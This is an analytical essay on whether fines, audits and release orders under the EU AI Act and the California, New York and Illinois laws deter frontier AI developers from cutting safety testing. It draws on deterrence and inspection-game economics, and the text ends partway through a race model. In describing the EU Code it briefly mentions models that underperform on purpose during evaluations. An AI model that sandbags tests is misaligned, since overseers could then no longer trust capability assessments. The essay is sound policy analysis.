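# Does regulatory enforcement stop AI developers from cutting safety testing under competitive pressure?

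## What the question asks and what the law now requires

Companies that train the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and competitors may already be selling their own models during that time. Suppose a developer has finished two of four planned weeks of tests when a rival releases a model of about the same ability. The developer may lose customers if it finishes the tests, but shipping now may put a model on the market before anyone has finished looking for its dangers. The European Union and several American states have passed laws relevant to this choice, backed by fines, but whether enforcing them changes what the developer does is an open question.

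Safety testing here means the evaluations a developer runs or commissions, before and after release, to find dangerous capabilities or failures in a model. An evaluation might test, for example, whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Corner-cutting means shortening, weakening, skipping or misreporting those tests to save time or money. Enforcement means anything an authority does to make developers comply with a rule, including document requests, inspections, audits, orders, fines and market bans.

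Deterrence is compliance that results from the prospect of getting caught and sanctioned. If a developer tests thoroughly because its customers insist on it or because its researchers would otherwise quit, that compliance is not deterrence. The detection rate is the probability that an authority both finds a violation and proves it. An official may know that a developer rushed its tests and still be unable to show that doing so broke a rule.

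An approval gate bars a product from sale until an authority has accepted the evidence that it is safe, as with new medicines and airliners. Under this system, the developer in the example gains nothing by skipping the last two weeks of testing, because the authority holds the model back until the evidence arrives. If the only sanction is a later fine, the developer can release the model first and risk being fined.

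### What a regulator can see from outside

A developer can cut corners in four ways, and an outsider's view of them varies a good deal.

A developer can cut safety testing by allowing less time for it. For example, testers might ask for twenty working days and get ten. The release date is public, but the date testing started usually is not, so a regulator relying on news reports usually can't tell how long testing lasted. Any outside evaluators the developer hired know how long they had, but their contracts may prevent them from disclosing it.

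A developer can cut safety testing by running fewer tests. This is the easiest kind of cut to spot, because developers commonly publish a system card, which reports a new model's safety tests and their results. If the last card reported a test for help with biological weapons and the new one doesn't, any reader can notice. But comparing cards won't reveal a test that the developer never ran. A developer may also have a legitimate reason to retire a test, such as that it is so easy every recent model passes it.

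Weaker tests are much harder to detect. A developer can list the same test in its system card but give the model fewer attempts, fewer tools or less computing time, or test a version trained to refuse dangerous requests. The score then understates what a determined user could get out of the model. (Specialists call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation".) A regulator who reads the card sees the tests listed with reassuringly low scores. To find out whether the tests were weakened, the regulator needs the exact settings or, better, the model itself and the staff to rerun the test.

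Finally, the developer can misreport results, so that the figures in the card differ from those in the logs. Readers may not be able to detect this from the card alone, so someone has to compare it with the raw outputs or an employee has to disclose the misreporting.

A regulator can detect missing tests fairly well from outside and can sometimes infer that tests were too short. To detect weak tests and false results, it needs the power to demand documents, samples and access to the model, so those powers deserve as much attention in the laws below as the size of the fines.

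### The European rules

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the developer's two extra weeks. It places special duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced capabilities could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. These duties apply whether or not the provider has promised to test, but the article doesn't specify which tests to run or how many days to spend on them.

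Much of that detail is in a voluntary document. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* what a signatory should do to meet the Act's safety duties. They chaired the working groups that wrote its chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Article 55 requires a provider that doesn't sign to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that a signatory complies with the Act.

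A signatory agrees to carry out a full risk assessment at least before placing a model on the market. Its evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art" and include open-ended probing for unexpected behaviour. Several provisions are meant to prevent weak testing. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as anyone misusing it in the relevant risk scenario could, and must guard against the model underperforming on purpose. They should have adequate computing budgets and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

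The Code is more specific about testing time than any of the state laws. Evaluation teams must have long enough to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. The same standard of time and resources applies to independent external evaluators. Twenty business days is four weeks, so the developer in the example would need both of its remaining weeks to reach that figure. The figure is not a fixed minimum, however, and a provider could argue that ten days was enough for a familiar test on a familiar kind of model.

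Signatories must use independent external evaluators as well as testing in-house, with two exceptions. The first is for a model "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The comparison rests on lightweight benchmarks, the absence of any materially different risk scenario, and what the developer knows of the two models' designs. A smaller variant of an existing product might therefore qualify, but a flagship built to beat a rival's usually should not. The second exception is for a signatory that looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. A developer that starts looking in the week of its rival's release would struggle to meet that condition. A signatory that uses this exception must treat the lack of external evaluation as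 an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code also helps the authorities check the testing. Each signatory sends the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, a Model Report that describes how the tests were run and what access and resources the evaluators had. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples will not expose a careful fraud, but they make it harder to present the results of a broken test as valid.

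The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. The AI Office may therefore not see the full test record until three weeks after the public has started using the model. The Code requires signatories to withhold, restrict or recall a model if they find its risks unacceptable, but they make that judgment themselves and don't need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

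The general-purpose rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists information requests, access to models and recalls among those powers. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

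The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules. It can also fine one that withholds requested information, supplies misleading information, refuses access to its model for an evaluation, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. The same maximum fine applies in every case, so a provider can't lower its maximum penalty by obstructing the Commission to hide bad testing. Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the provider and give it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

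### The American state laws

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that states how it assesses catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and what safeguards it applies. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

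The statute lists ten subjects that the framework must address, including the use of third parties to assess risks, but does not specify what the developer must say about them. It does not require any particular test, a minimum duration for testing, or a score above which the developer must hold a model back. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The statute bans materially false or misleading statements in both the report and the framework, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

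A large frontier developer that breaks its own framework, publishes a false statement or fails to file a required document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state Attorney General can sue for it. The enacted text has no higher tier of $10 million, though some secondary accounts report one. That figure probably comes from an earlier draft, since a California Assembly staff analysis lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the amendments.

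SB 53 does not give any office its own power to inspect a developer or test a model, so detecting violations depends on published documents, incident reports and employees. The law protects staff responsible for managing the most serious risks, who are the people most likely to know that a test was cut short, if they report a violation to the Attorney General. According to the same Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which leaves out some of the outside specialists a developer might hire for testing.

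An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, was stricter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it required annual audits by independent assessors and set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. SB 53 dropped the audits and the requirement to disclose testing procedures.

The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law requires large frontier developers to establish and publish safety protocols. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and lowered the maximum penalties. A first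 violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million, down from $30 million. Both states therefore cut their maximum penalties to a tenth of an earlier figure. New York also dropped third-party audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

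Illinois' Senate Bill 315 is the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Its penalties match New York's, and only the Illinois attorney general can enforce them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date for the annual audits as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report and give the full report to the state on request.

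Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works. That seems right, but the timing of the audits limits this shift. A developer can release several models between annual audits, and an auditor will usually examine a rushed model after the public already has it.

A federal bill from September 2026 proposes daily fines, so a developer would pay more the longer it stayed in violation.

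| Law | Duty that bears on testing | Outside check | Penalty ceiling | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 101 | Evaluate models to the state of the art, including adversarial testing | Commission can demand information, model access and corrective measures | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
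| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; publish summaries of risk assessments | Incident reports and whistleblowers; no audit | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Establish and publish safety protocols | Incident reports; no audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Effective 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Adopt and publish a safety framework | Annual independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Audits from 1 January 2028 |

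### Required tests and kept promises

The European law requires providers to test whether or not they have promised to. The American state laws mostly require a developer to state what it will do, and California's makes it liable if it then does something else. A developer can stay compliant with a law of that sort by promising less.

The developer in the opening example might have a published framework that requires outside experts to test every new model for four weeks. If it ships a model after two, it has broken its own framework, and California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework instead requires testing "over a period appropriate to the model", the developer can ship after the same two weeks and has arguably broken nothing. The model is equally under-tested in both cases, but the penalty falls on the company that made the more demanding promise,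 so a cautious lawyer would advise keeping the framework vague.

A developer that has already made the stricter promise can revise it. California law requires large developers to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it does not require anyone to approve the change or judge the justification. A developer could apparently meet the justification requirement by writing that its competitors test for two weeks.

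A developer can weaken its framework only so far, because the framework must still cover all ten listed subjects. The developer must also make the change in public, and some may keep a stricter rule to avoid embarrassment in front of customers, journalists and their own staff. The bill's findings state an intent "to create more transparency", and an honest but weak framework partly achieves that. The ban on false statements applies however little the developer has promised, so a weak framework cannot make misreporting lawful. Whether the other three forms of corner-cutting (less time, fewer tests and weaker tests) are lawful depends on what the developer wrote in its framework.

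An Illinois-style audit does not remove the problem. Latham & Watkins call it a compliance audit, and an auditor who checks compliance with a vague framework can truthfully report that the developer complied. Crowell & Moring describe a somewhat broader audit of the model's risks and the measures against them. Auditors who read their task that way could at least report that the testing was thin, although that finding would not in itself establish a violation.

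The European rules are soft in some of the same ways. Under the Code (Samwald and colleagues), each signatory defines the level of risk it will accept, though its risk tiers must be measurable and justified, and it must add a safety margin. Many duties require only "appropriate" measures, which can mean best practice, and the Code defines best practice by what the providers themselves accept as best. If every developer shortened its tests under pressure from the others, that part of the standard would weaken too.

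The EU and California laws also require different proof. If a developer tests for ten days instead of twenty and regulators find out, the European Commission must still show that ten days fell short of the state of the art, and the developer will have experts ready to dispute that. California's Attorney General needs to show only that the developer's framework promised twenty days, but can do so only if the developer put that promise in writing.

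## How detection and penalty size enter a developer's decision

Economists usually model a company's choice to obey a rule as a comparison between what it would gain from breaking the rule and what it expects to pay. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, gave this comparison its modern form. He assumed that people commit an offence if its expected utility (roughly, how much they value the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources elsewhere. For an offence that brings in Y, with probability p of conviction and a punishment equivalent to losing f, the expected utility is:

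EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

A risk-neutral developer cares only about how much money it makes on average. Let G be what it gains by cutting corners on safety testing, q the probability of detection, and F the penalty. If it cuts corners, it ends up with G − F if an authority catches it and G otherwise, for an average of G − qF. It therefore complies when the expected penalty, qF, is greater than G.

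The formula assumes that the developer keeps its gain after paying the fine. That is realistic in a race, because the fine doesn't take away the two weeks the developer gained on its rivals.

*Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) describes a population of firms, each of which complies if doing so costs no more than the chance of inspection multiplied by the fine. Because costs differ between firms, raising the chance of inspection or the fine brings more of them into compliance. The size of the increase depends on how many firms had costs just above the expected fine. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a higher fine might change the behaviour of one company or none.

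### A worked example

The following figures are hypothetical. A developer earns $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day. It can skip the last two weeks of testing, and doing so would raise its revenue by 5% over those 14 days. G is then about $77 million. (This overstates the gain somewhat, since revenue isn't profit, but the developer also saves the cost of the tests.)

A single fine of $1 million, California's maximum per violation, can't deter this developer even if detection is certain. The state would need to prove 77 violations to cancel the gain. A fine of 3% of turnover, the European maximum for a company this size, is $1.2 billion. It deters the developer once q exceeds about 6.4%, or roughly one violation in sixteen.

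That favorable result for the European rules depends on the gain ending after two weeks. If the customers who came early stay and revenue remains 5% higher, the gain reaches $1.2 billion after about 219 days. After that, the maximum fine is too small to offset the gain, even if detection is certain.

The result changes even more if the developer thinks it is competing for one very large prize. Suppose the first company to reach some level of capability will earn $500 billion, and skipping the tests adds one percentage point to this developer's chance of winning. G is then $5 billion, over four times the European maximum fine of $1.2 billion. If detection were certain, that fine would deter the developer only if skipping the tests added less than 0.24 percentage points to its chance of winning. With a 25% detection rate, the limit is 0.06 points. No one can reliably estimate such small changes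 in probability, so the decision may depend on how optimistic the developer's executives are.

### How large a fine should be

The fine that economists recommend may differ from the fine needed to deter a violation. In *Law, Public Enforcement of*, a survey of the theory, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain that when the detection rate is fixed and offenders are risk-neutral, the best fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection, because the expected fine then equals the harm. For example, if skipping tests adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion accident, the expected harm is $100 million. With a detection rate of 10%, the fine should be $1 billion. The developer in the example would comply, because the expected fine of $100 million exceeds the $77 million it gains by skipping the tests.

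Under this rule, a company that stood to gain $150 million by skipping the tests would skip them and pay the penalty. In theory this is a good outcome, because the gain exceeds the harm. That conclusion is harder to accept in a race, because much of what a developer earns by releasing early is revenue its rivals lose, so its private gain overstates any benefit to society.

The fine in the example also applies whether or not skipping the tests leads to an accident. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a dangerous act with fining the harm it causes, and one advantage of fining the act is that the fine can be much smaller. A developer might be able to pay $1 billion for inadequate testing, but few companies could pay $100 billion after a catastrophe. However, setting the fine requires an estimate of the expected harm, and estimates of the chance that an untested model causes a disaster vary enormously.

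If an authority can also choose the detection rate, in theory it should set very large fines and inspect rarely. Becker pointed out that catching offenders is expensive, while a fine only transfers money. An authority can therefore save money by halving its inspections and doubling the fine, which leaves the expected penalty unchanged. By the same logic, it should keep cutting inspections and raising the fine until the fine is enormous and almost nobody pays it.

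### Why a bigger fine can't simply replace detection

Developers may respond differently to a 10% chance of paying $1.2 billion than to a 5% chance of paying $2.4 billion, even though both have an expected cost of $120 million.

Developers may differ in their attitude to risk. Becker showed that a percentage rise in the fine deters a risk-averse offender more than an equal percentage rise in the chance of conviction, while the reverse holds for a risk-seeking one. He noted that people with judicial experience commonly thought the chance of conviction mattered more, which in his framework implies that offenders are risk-seeking. It isn't obvious which type a frontier developer is. A profitable company with a diversified business might fear a huge fine, while one that expects to fail unless it beats its competitors may be quite willing to risk one.

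Fines also arrive late. An authority has to investigate, hear the company's defence and possibly win an appeal, while the revenue from an early release comes in immediately. If a developer pays the $1.2 billion fine after three years and discounts future money at 15% a year, it is worth about $789 million on the day the developer decides. The detection rate needed to deter the developer therefore rises from 6.4% to 9.7%.

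A company can't pay a fine larger than its assets. Heyes describes firms that face such fines as "judgement proof", and cites research by Ringleb and Wiggins on large American corporations that put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets. A well-funded frontier developer could probably survive a fine of 3% of turnover, but a smaller one that depends on investors' money might go bankrupt at a much lower amount, and raising the penalty above that amount does not deter it further.

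Courts and officials may also hesitate to impose the maximum penalty. Heyes quotes Winston Harrington, an economist who studied pollution enforcement, on the danger that severe but rarely used penalties "might seem capricious and unfair". Polinsky and Shavell treat fairness as a constraint on the size of sanctions, so the detection rate may have to rise to maintain deterrence. In the example, if everyone expects a court to impose a tenth of the maximum, the fine is effectively $120 million and the necessary detection rate rises to 64%. Settlements also weaken deterrence, because a company settles only if that leaves it better off than a trial would.

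Finally, the people who decide to cut the tests usually don't pay the fine. Polinsky and Shavell note that fines on firms often fall on shareholders and customers who aren't responsible for the harm. In principle, shareholders can solve this with contracts that punish managers for violations, but contracts can impose only financial penalties, and a manager may not have enough money to match the harm. Polinsky and Shavell therefore think a threat of prison for individuals is sometimes worthwhile even when the company can pay. An executive who expects a large bonus for launching this quarter, and expects to leave before any investigation ends, may have a personal G and F very different from the company's.

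Heyes explains that once a firm has decided to break a rule, how far it goes depends only on how much the penalty rises as the violation gets worse. If the fine is the same for skipping one week of tests as for skipping all of them, a developer that has skipped one week has no legal reason to run the rest. Imposing the maximum penalty for every breach would remove the incentive to choose the lesser violation, which economists call "marginal deterrence".

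### Orders that take away the lead

An order that delays or blocks a release works differently, because it removes the lead a developer would gain by skipping tests. If an authority learns of the missing tests before launch and holds the model back until the developer has run them, skipping them brings the developer no closer to winning the $500 billion prize, so the size of the prize no longer matters.

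An order to keep a model off the market can also deter a developer when detection is uncertain. Suppose skipping tests gains the developer two weeks, but it has a probability q of getting caught and having to withhold its model for eight weeks. The expected delay is 8q weeks, which exceeds the two-week lead when q is above 25%. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the prize, provided that each week of delay reduces the chance of winning by as much as each week of lead increases it. The developer's expected loss from a delay grows with the prize, so regulators don't have to lengthen the delay to keep its effect, as they would have to raise a fine.

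Polinsky and Shavell include the loss of a business's right to operate in a market among sanctions that "incapacitate", which prevent harm by removing someone's ability to cause it. A sanction used for this purpose doesn't need to be larger when detection is less likely, because it doesn't rely on deterrence. An approval gate also stops a developer from releasing a model without the required report and going undetected, but the authority still has to recognise weak tests and false results in the evidence.

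Orders also have limits. An order issued three months after release can't undo the sales or harm that have already happened, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people will already have copies. An official may also be reluctant to withdraw a product that millions of people use at work. A mistaken order can make an honest developer fall behind its competitors, which would probably hurt it more than a mistaken fine.

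### When the inspector also chooses

So far q has been a fixed number, like the chance of rain, which doesn't depend on what people do. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that this is a basic mistake, which he called the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", because police patrol less when drivers stop speeding. He modelled enforcement as a game in which each side responds to the other, and applied the result to regulated industries as well as motorists.

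In a simplified version for AI testing, a developer that cuts corners gains G and pays a penalty F if the regulator inspects it, since an inspection always proves a violation. The regulator spends K on each inspection and values catching a violation at B. Assume that B is larger than K and that F is larger than G.

If the regulator always inspects, the developer complies. The regulator is then wasting money and would rather stop inspecting, at which point the developer starts cutting corners again, which gives the regulator a reason to resume. No fixed pair of choices is stable. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides act unpredictably, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options:

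- The regulator inspects with probability G/F, which makes the expected fine exactly equal to the gain.
- The developer violates with probability K/B, which makes the expected value of a catch exactly equal to the cost of inspecting.

In Tsebelis's model, the size of the fine changes how often the regulator inspects, but not how often the developer cuts corners. If the developer gains $77 million by cutting corners and the fine is $1.2 billion, the regulator inspects 6.4% of releases. If legislators double the fine, it inspects 3.2%. If an inspection costs $2 million and the regulator values catching a violation at $20 million, the developer cuts corners on 10% of its releases under either fine. The larger fine saves the regulator money but doesn't increase safety testing. Rewards for compliance don't reduce violations in the model either. Tsebelis accepts that a higher penalty may reduce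 violations in the short run, but he expects enforcers to notice and inspect less until violations return to their old level. To reduce violations permanently, legislators would have to change the inspector's payoffs, for example by making inspections cheaper.

This result holds only if the fine already exceeds the gain. If F is $1 million and G is $77 million, the developer violates every time, whatever the regulator does. In the example, raising the fine from $1 million to $1.2 billion would therefore cut violations from all releases to 10% of them, but raising it further would not reduce them any more.

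Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that the model's result fails when the policy-maker moves first. They also argued that, when both sides move simultaneously, the result holds only if the available policies are discrete (such as inspecting or not inspecting) and the change in payoffs is small enough. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call the first-mover position leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. In the example, a regulator could commit to inspecting a random 7% of releases. The expected fine would then be $84 million, more than the $77 million gain, so the developer would always comply. Doubling the fine at the same inspection rate would deter gains of up to $168 million, so larger fines deter more, as Becker described.

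Tsebelis claimed in 1989 that his result survives when the two sides move in sequence. He argued that police who inspect more than the equilibrium rate will see violations stop and then want to cut back. That shows why a commitment is hard to keep, but it doesn't apply to an inspector who can't cut back. In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), Tsebelis defended the original conclusion with two more models, one in which each side lacks information about the other and one with more than two strategies.

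Committing to enforcement in advance doesn't fully solve the problem either. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, found that in a version of the game where the inspector moves first, strengthening the inspector's incentive to enforce the law increases the frequency of violations. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, consider enforcement that can also repair the harm from a violation. An enforcer who waits can match its effort to the violations that have occurred, so it may lose something by committing in advance.

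For AI, much depends on whether the law fixes how often developers are checked. Illinois's annual audits will take place whether or not anyone suspects a violation, so the state can't check less often after a few clean reports, though an auditor could still become less thorough. The European Commission has more discretion over when to demand documents or test a model, so its position is closer to that of Tsebelis's police. There are also so few frontier developers that a well-staffed authority could examine every major release, and would then have little need to pick releases at random.

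### Concentrating on past violators

The simple condition does not easily explain why firms obey environmental law as often as they do. In Connecticut, firms complied much of the time even though penalties were rare and small. Officials issued notices for about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 of those cases, and the average penalty was $221, according to figures from Harrington that Heyes reports.

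Harrington's explanation, in a 1988 model, was that an agency can treat firms differently according to their record. In the simplest version, as Heyes describes it, the agency puts firms that passed their last inspection in one group and firms that failed in another. A firm in the first group that is caught violating the rules pays nothing but moves to the second group, where any further violation brings the maximum fine. A firm in the second group returns to the first if it passes an inspection, so it has an incentive to comply both to avoid the fine and to regain the lenient treatment.

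A hypothetical developer gains $77 million each time it skips tests and faces a maximum fine of $60 million. Under ordinary enforcement, it would never comply, even if it were certain to be caught. Now suppose the authority inspects half the releases of developers in good standing and every release of those that failed their last inspection. The developer values each later release at 90% of the one before.

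A developer in the strict group can comply once, return to good standing and cut corners again until it is sent back, when it complies again. Repeating this cycle gives it future gains worth about $478 million today. If it instead stays in the strict group and pays the fine on every release, it nets $17 million each time, or $170 million in total. It therefore complies whenever it is in the strict group, which is a third of all its releases. The fine produces this compliance even though it would be too small to have any effect in a single encounter. With a fine of $1 million, the scheme fails because the developer nets $76 million per release, or $760 million in total, by ignoring the authority.

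*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) found that Harrington's result depends heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the agency knows their compliance costs. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested Harrington's model in a laboratory, where participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts.

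Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory Dealing*, explained the same puzzle differently, suggesting that an agency tolerates some violations in exchange for compliance elsewhere. Suppose following each of two rules costs a firm $15 million, and the maximum fine for breaking either is $10 million. If the agency punishes both violations, the firm breaks both rules and pays $20 million in fines. If the agency offers to ignore one violation as long as the firm obeys the other rule, the firm will spend $15 million to comply with it. An AI regulator might similarly overlook a late report from a developer that ran all its tests. The same deal is harmful when the fine is already large enough to make the firm obey both rules, because the firm will then obey only one.

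I would expect Harrington's approach to be weaker in a race than in pollution control.

A factory expects to face the same inspectors for decades, so the threat of strict treatment later gives it a reason to comply now. A developer that thinks the next two releases will decide the race has much less reason to care how regulators treat it afterwards. Letting first-time violators off is also risky if the first inadequately tested model could cause a disaster.

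### What harsh enforcement can cost

Larger fines and more frequent inspections can have side effects that cancel part of the deterrence they add. One comes from mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell show that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence just as acquitting the guilty does, because it narrows the difference between what a violator and a complier expect to pay. If e₁ is the chance that a violator under investigation escapes and e₂ the chance that a complier under investigation gets a penalty, a company violates when:

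G > (1 − e₁ − e₂) × qF

In this formula, q is only the chance of being investigated. A 10% chance of investigation and a $1.2 billion fine give an expected penalty of $120 million. If the error rates e₁ and e₂ are 20% and 15%, the expected penalty falls to $78 million, barely above the $77 million gain. Such errors seem more likely under the European "state of the art" standard than under a written promise to test for twenty days. Fear of a wrongful penalty can also lead companies to take excessive precautions, such as running redundant tests mainly to protect themselves in court.

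Firms can also spend money to make violations harder to detect. Heyes describes his own 1993 model, in which a firm can invest in "uninspectability", for instance by adding clean but useless sections to a plant so that an inspector is less likely to sample the illegal outlet. More frequent inspections or harsher penalties encourage this investment and can make pollution worse. More thorough inspections have the opposite effect, because concealment then achieves less. An AI developer could similarly hide weak testing by keeping few records or showing inspectors its best-run evaluations. If the analogy holds, a regulator should prefer a few thorough inspections, with access to logs and staff, to many superficial ones.

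A developer can also hire lawyers to reduce or avoid a penalty. Heyes reports a model by Kambhu in which firms can pay to reduce their fines, and a stricter standard leads violators to spend more on legal defence and less on complying. In a related model, Nowell and Shogren found that raising the fine for illegal dumping could increase dumping, but making legal disposal cheaper reliably reduced it. Regulators could similarly make proper AI testing quicker and cheaper, perhaps by keeping qualified outside evaluators available at short notice. This would reduce G without giving the developer anything to contest in court.

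Heavy penalties can also discourage companies from reporting their own violations. A developer may discover a month after release that one of its tests was faulty, and everyone is much safer if the developer tells the authority. Polinsky and Shavell propose charging violators who report themselves slightly less than the expected penalty. With a 10% detection rate and a $1.2 billion fine, a developer that confessed might pay $119 million instead of facing an expected $120 million. Deterrence barely changes, the authority saves the cost of an investigation, and work on the problem can begin. This only works if the expected penalty for concealing a violation is higher than the penalty for confessing. Heyes describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which too high a fine for the original violation stops firms reporting it, so more faulty equipment stays unrepaired.

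Fines may also weaken people's sense of obligation to follow a rule. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini reported that when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. One interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting and now felt they were paying for a service. Heyes cites similar work by Frey on "motivational crowding-out", where people become less willing to do something voluntarily as others try harder to force them. A $1 million fine could have this effect on a developer whose staff had regarded full testing as an obligation, since a manager could now budget for the fine as a launch expense. Companies may respond differently from parents, though, and the day-care fines were small. A penalty larger than the gain from cutting tests would deter even a developer that saw it purely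 as a price.

### What sets the detection rate

q is the probability that a violation is both found and proven. If the chance of finding a violation is 30% and the chance of then proving it is 40%, q is only 12%. For AI testing, four channels contribute to q.

Published documents are the cheapest source of evidence, but they mainly reveal missing tests. They would raise the probability of detection, q, more if developers had to state when testing began and ended and what settings they used. Because developers write the documents themselves, this evidence is most useful for catching careless violations.

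Whistleblowers can reveal things that published documents leave out, including pressure to finish early. If ten employees know about a skipped test and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. Legal protection makes each employee feel safer and more likely to report, while a developer can lower the overall chance of a report by telling fewer people.

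Regulators' own tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability the developer didn't report. This is strong evidence that the developer's testing missed something, but weaker evidence of a violation, because the regulator may have used a technique that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests.

**Audits** are the most direct check on misreporting if the auditor sees the raw logs. How much they raise q also depends on the auditor's skill and independence and on the audit's breadth.

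These channels can reinforce one another. If, to use invented figures, documents have a 5% chance of exposing a violation, whistleblowers 18% and a regulator's test 10%, and the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 30%. In practice, though, a developer that hides a violation well from one channel will probably hide it from the others too. One channel can also raise a suspicion that another proves, as when an auditor learns from an employee's tip which logs to read.

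A clean official record is weak evidence about the detection rate, q. Heyes notes that agencies usually count a firm as compliant unless the agency has shown that it isn't. He cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were. Developers can't observe q directly either. Polinsky and Shavell note that behaviour depends on the detection rate people perceive, and that people may be slow to notice an increase in enforcement. An AI authority that doubles its technical staff may therefore see little change in testing until developers learn that it has caught someone.

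## Formal models of a race with inspections and sanctions

A developer deciding how much to test responds to its rivals as well as to the regulator, and may shorten its tests because a rival is about to release a model. Race models account for this by making the gain from cutting corners depend on what competitors do, whereas the calculations so far treated it as a fixed sum. Race models can therefore show when one developer's corner-cutting spreads to the others and how strong a sanction must be to prevent that.

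This literature largely starts with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016), which models teams competing to develop AI. Much of the later work on sanctions builds on the model in Han, Pereira and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019). They used a model because data on AI races are hard to get, so their results follow from assumptions rather than observations of how companies behave.

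### A race between two developers

Two developers race to complete W rounds of development. In each round, a developer chooses SAFE (following safety precautions) or UNSAFE (ignoring them). A SAFE developer pays a cost c and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, so it finishes in W/s rounds. If W is 100 and s is 1.5, that is about 67 rounds.

The developers share a modest market benefit b in every round, in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first also wins a much larger prize B, which they split if they tie. An unsafe developer risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of disaster is p_r if it is unsafe in every round, and half of p_r if it is unsafe in half of them.

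Han and colleagues count payoffs per round, so a developer that wins the prize sooner has a higher payoff. When the race is short, B/W is so much larger than b and c that both can be ignored. The average payoffs are then:

- If both developers are safe, each gets B/2W.
- If one is unsafe, it gets (1 − p_r) × sB/W and the safe one gets nothing.
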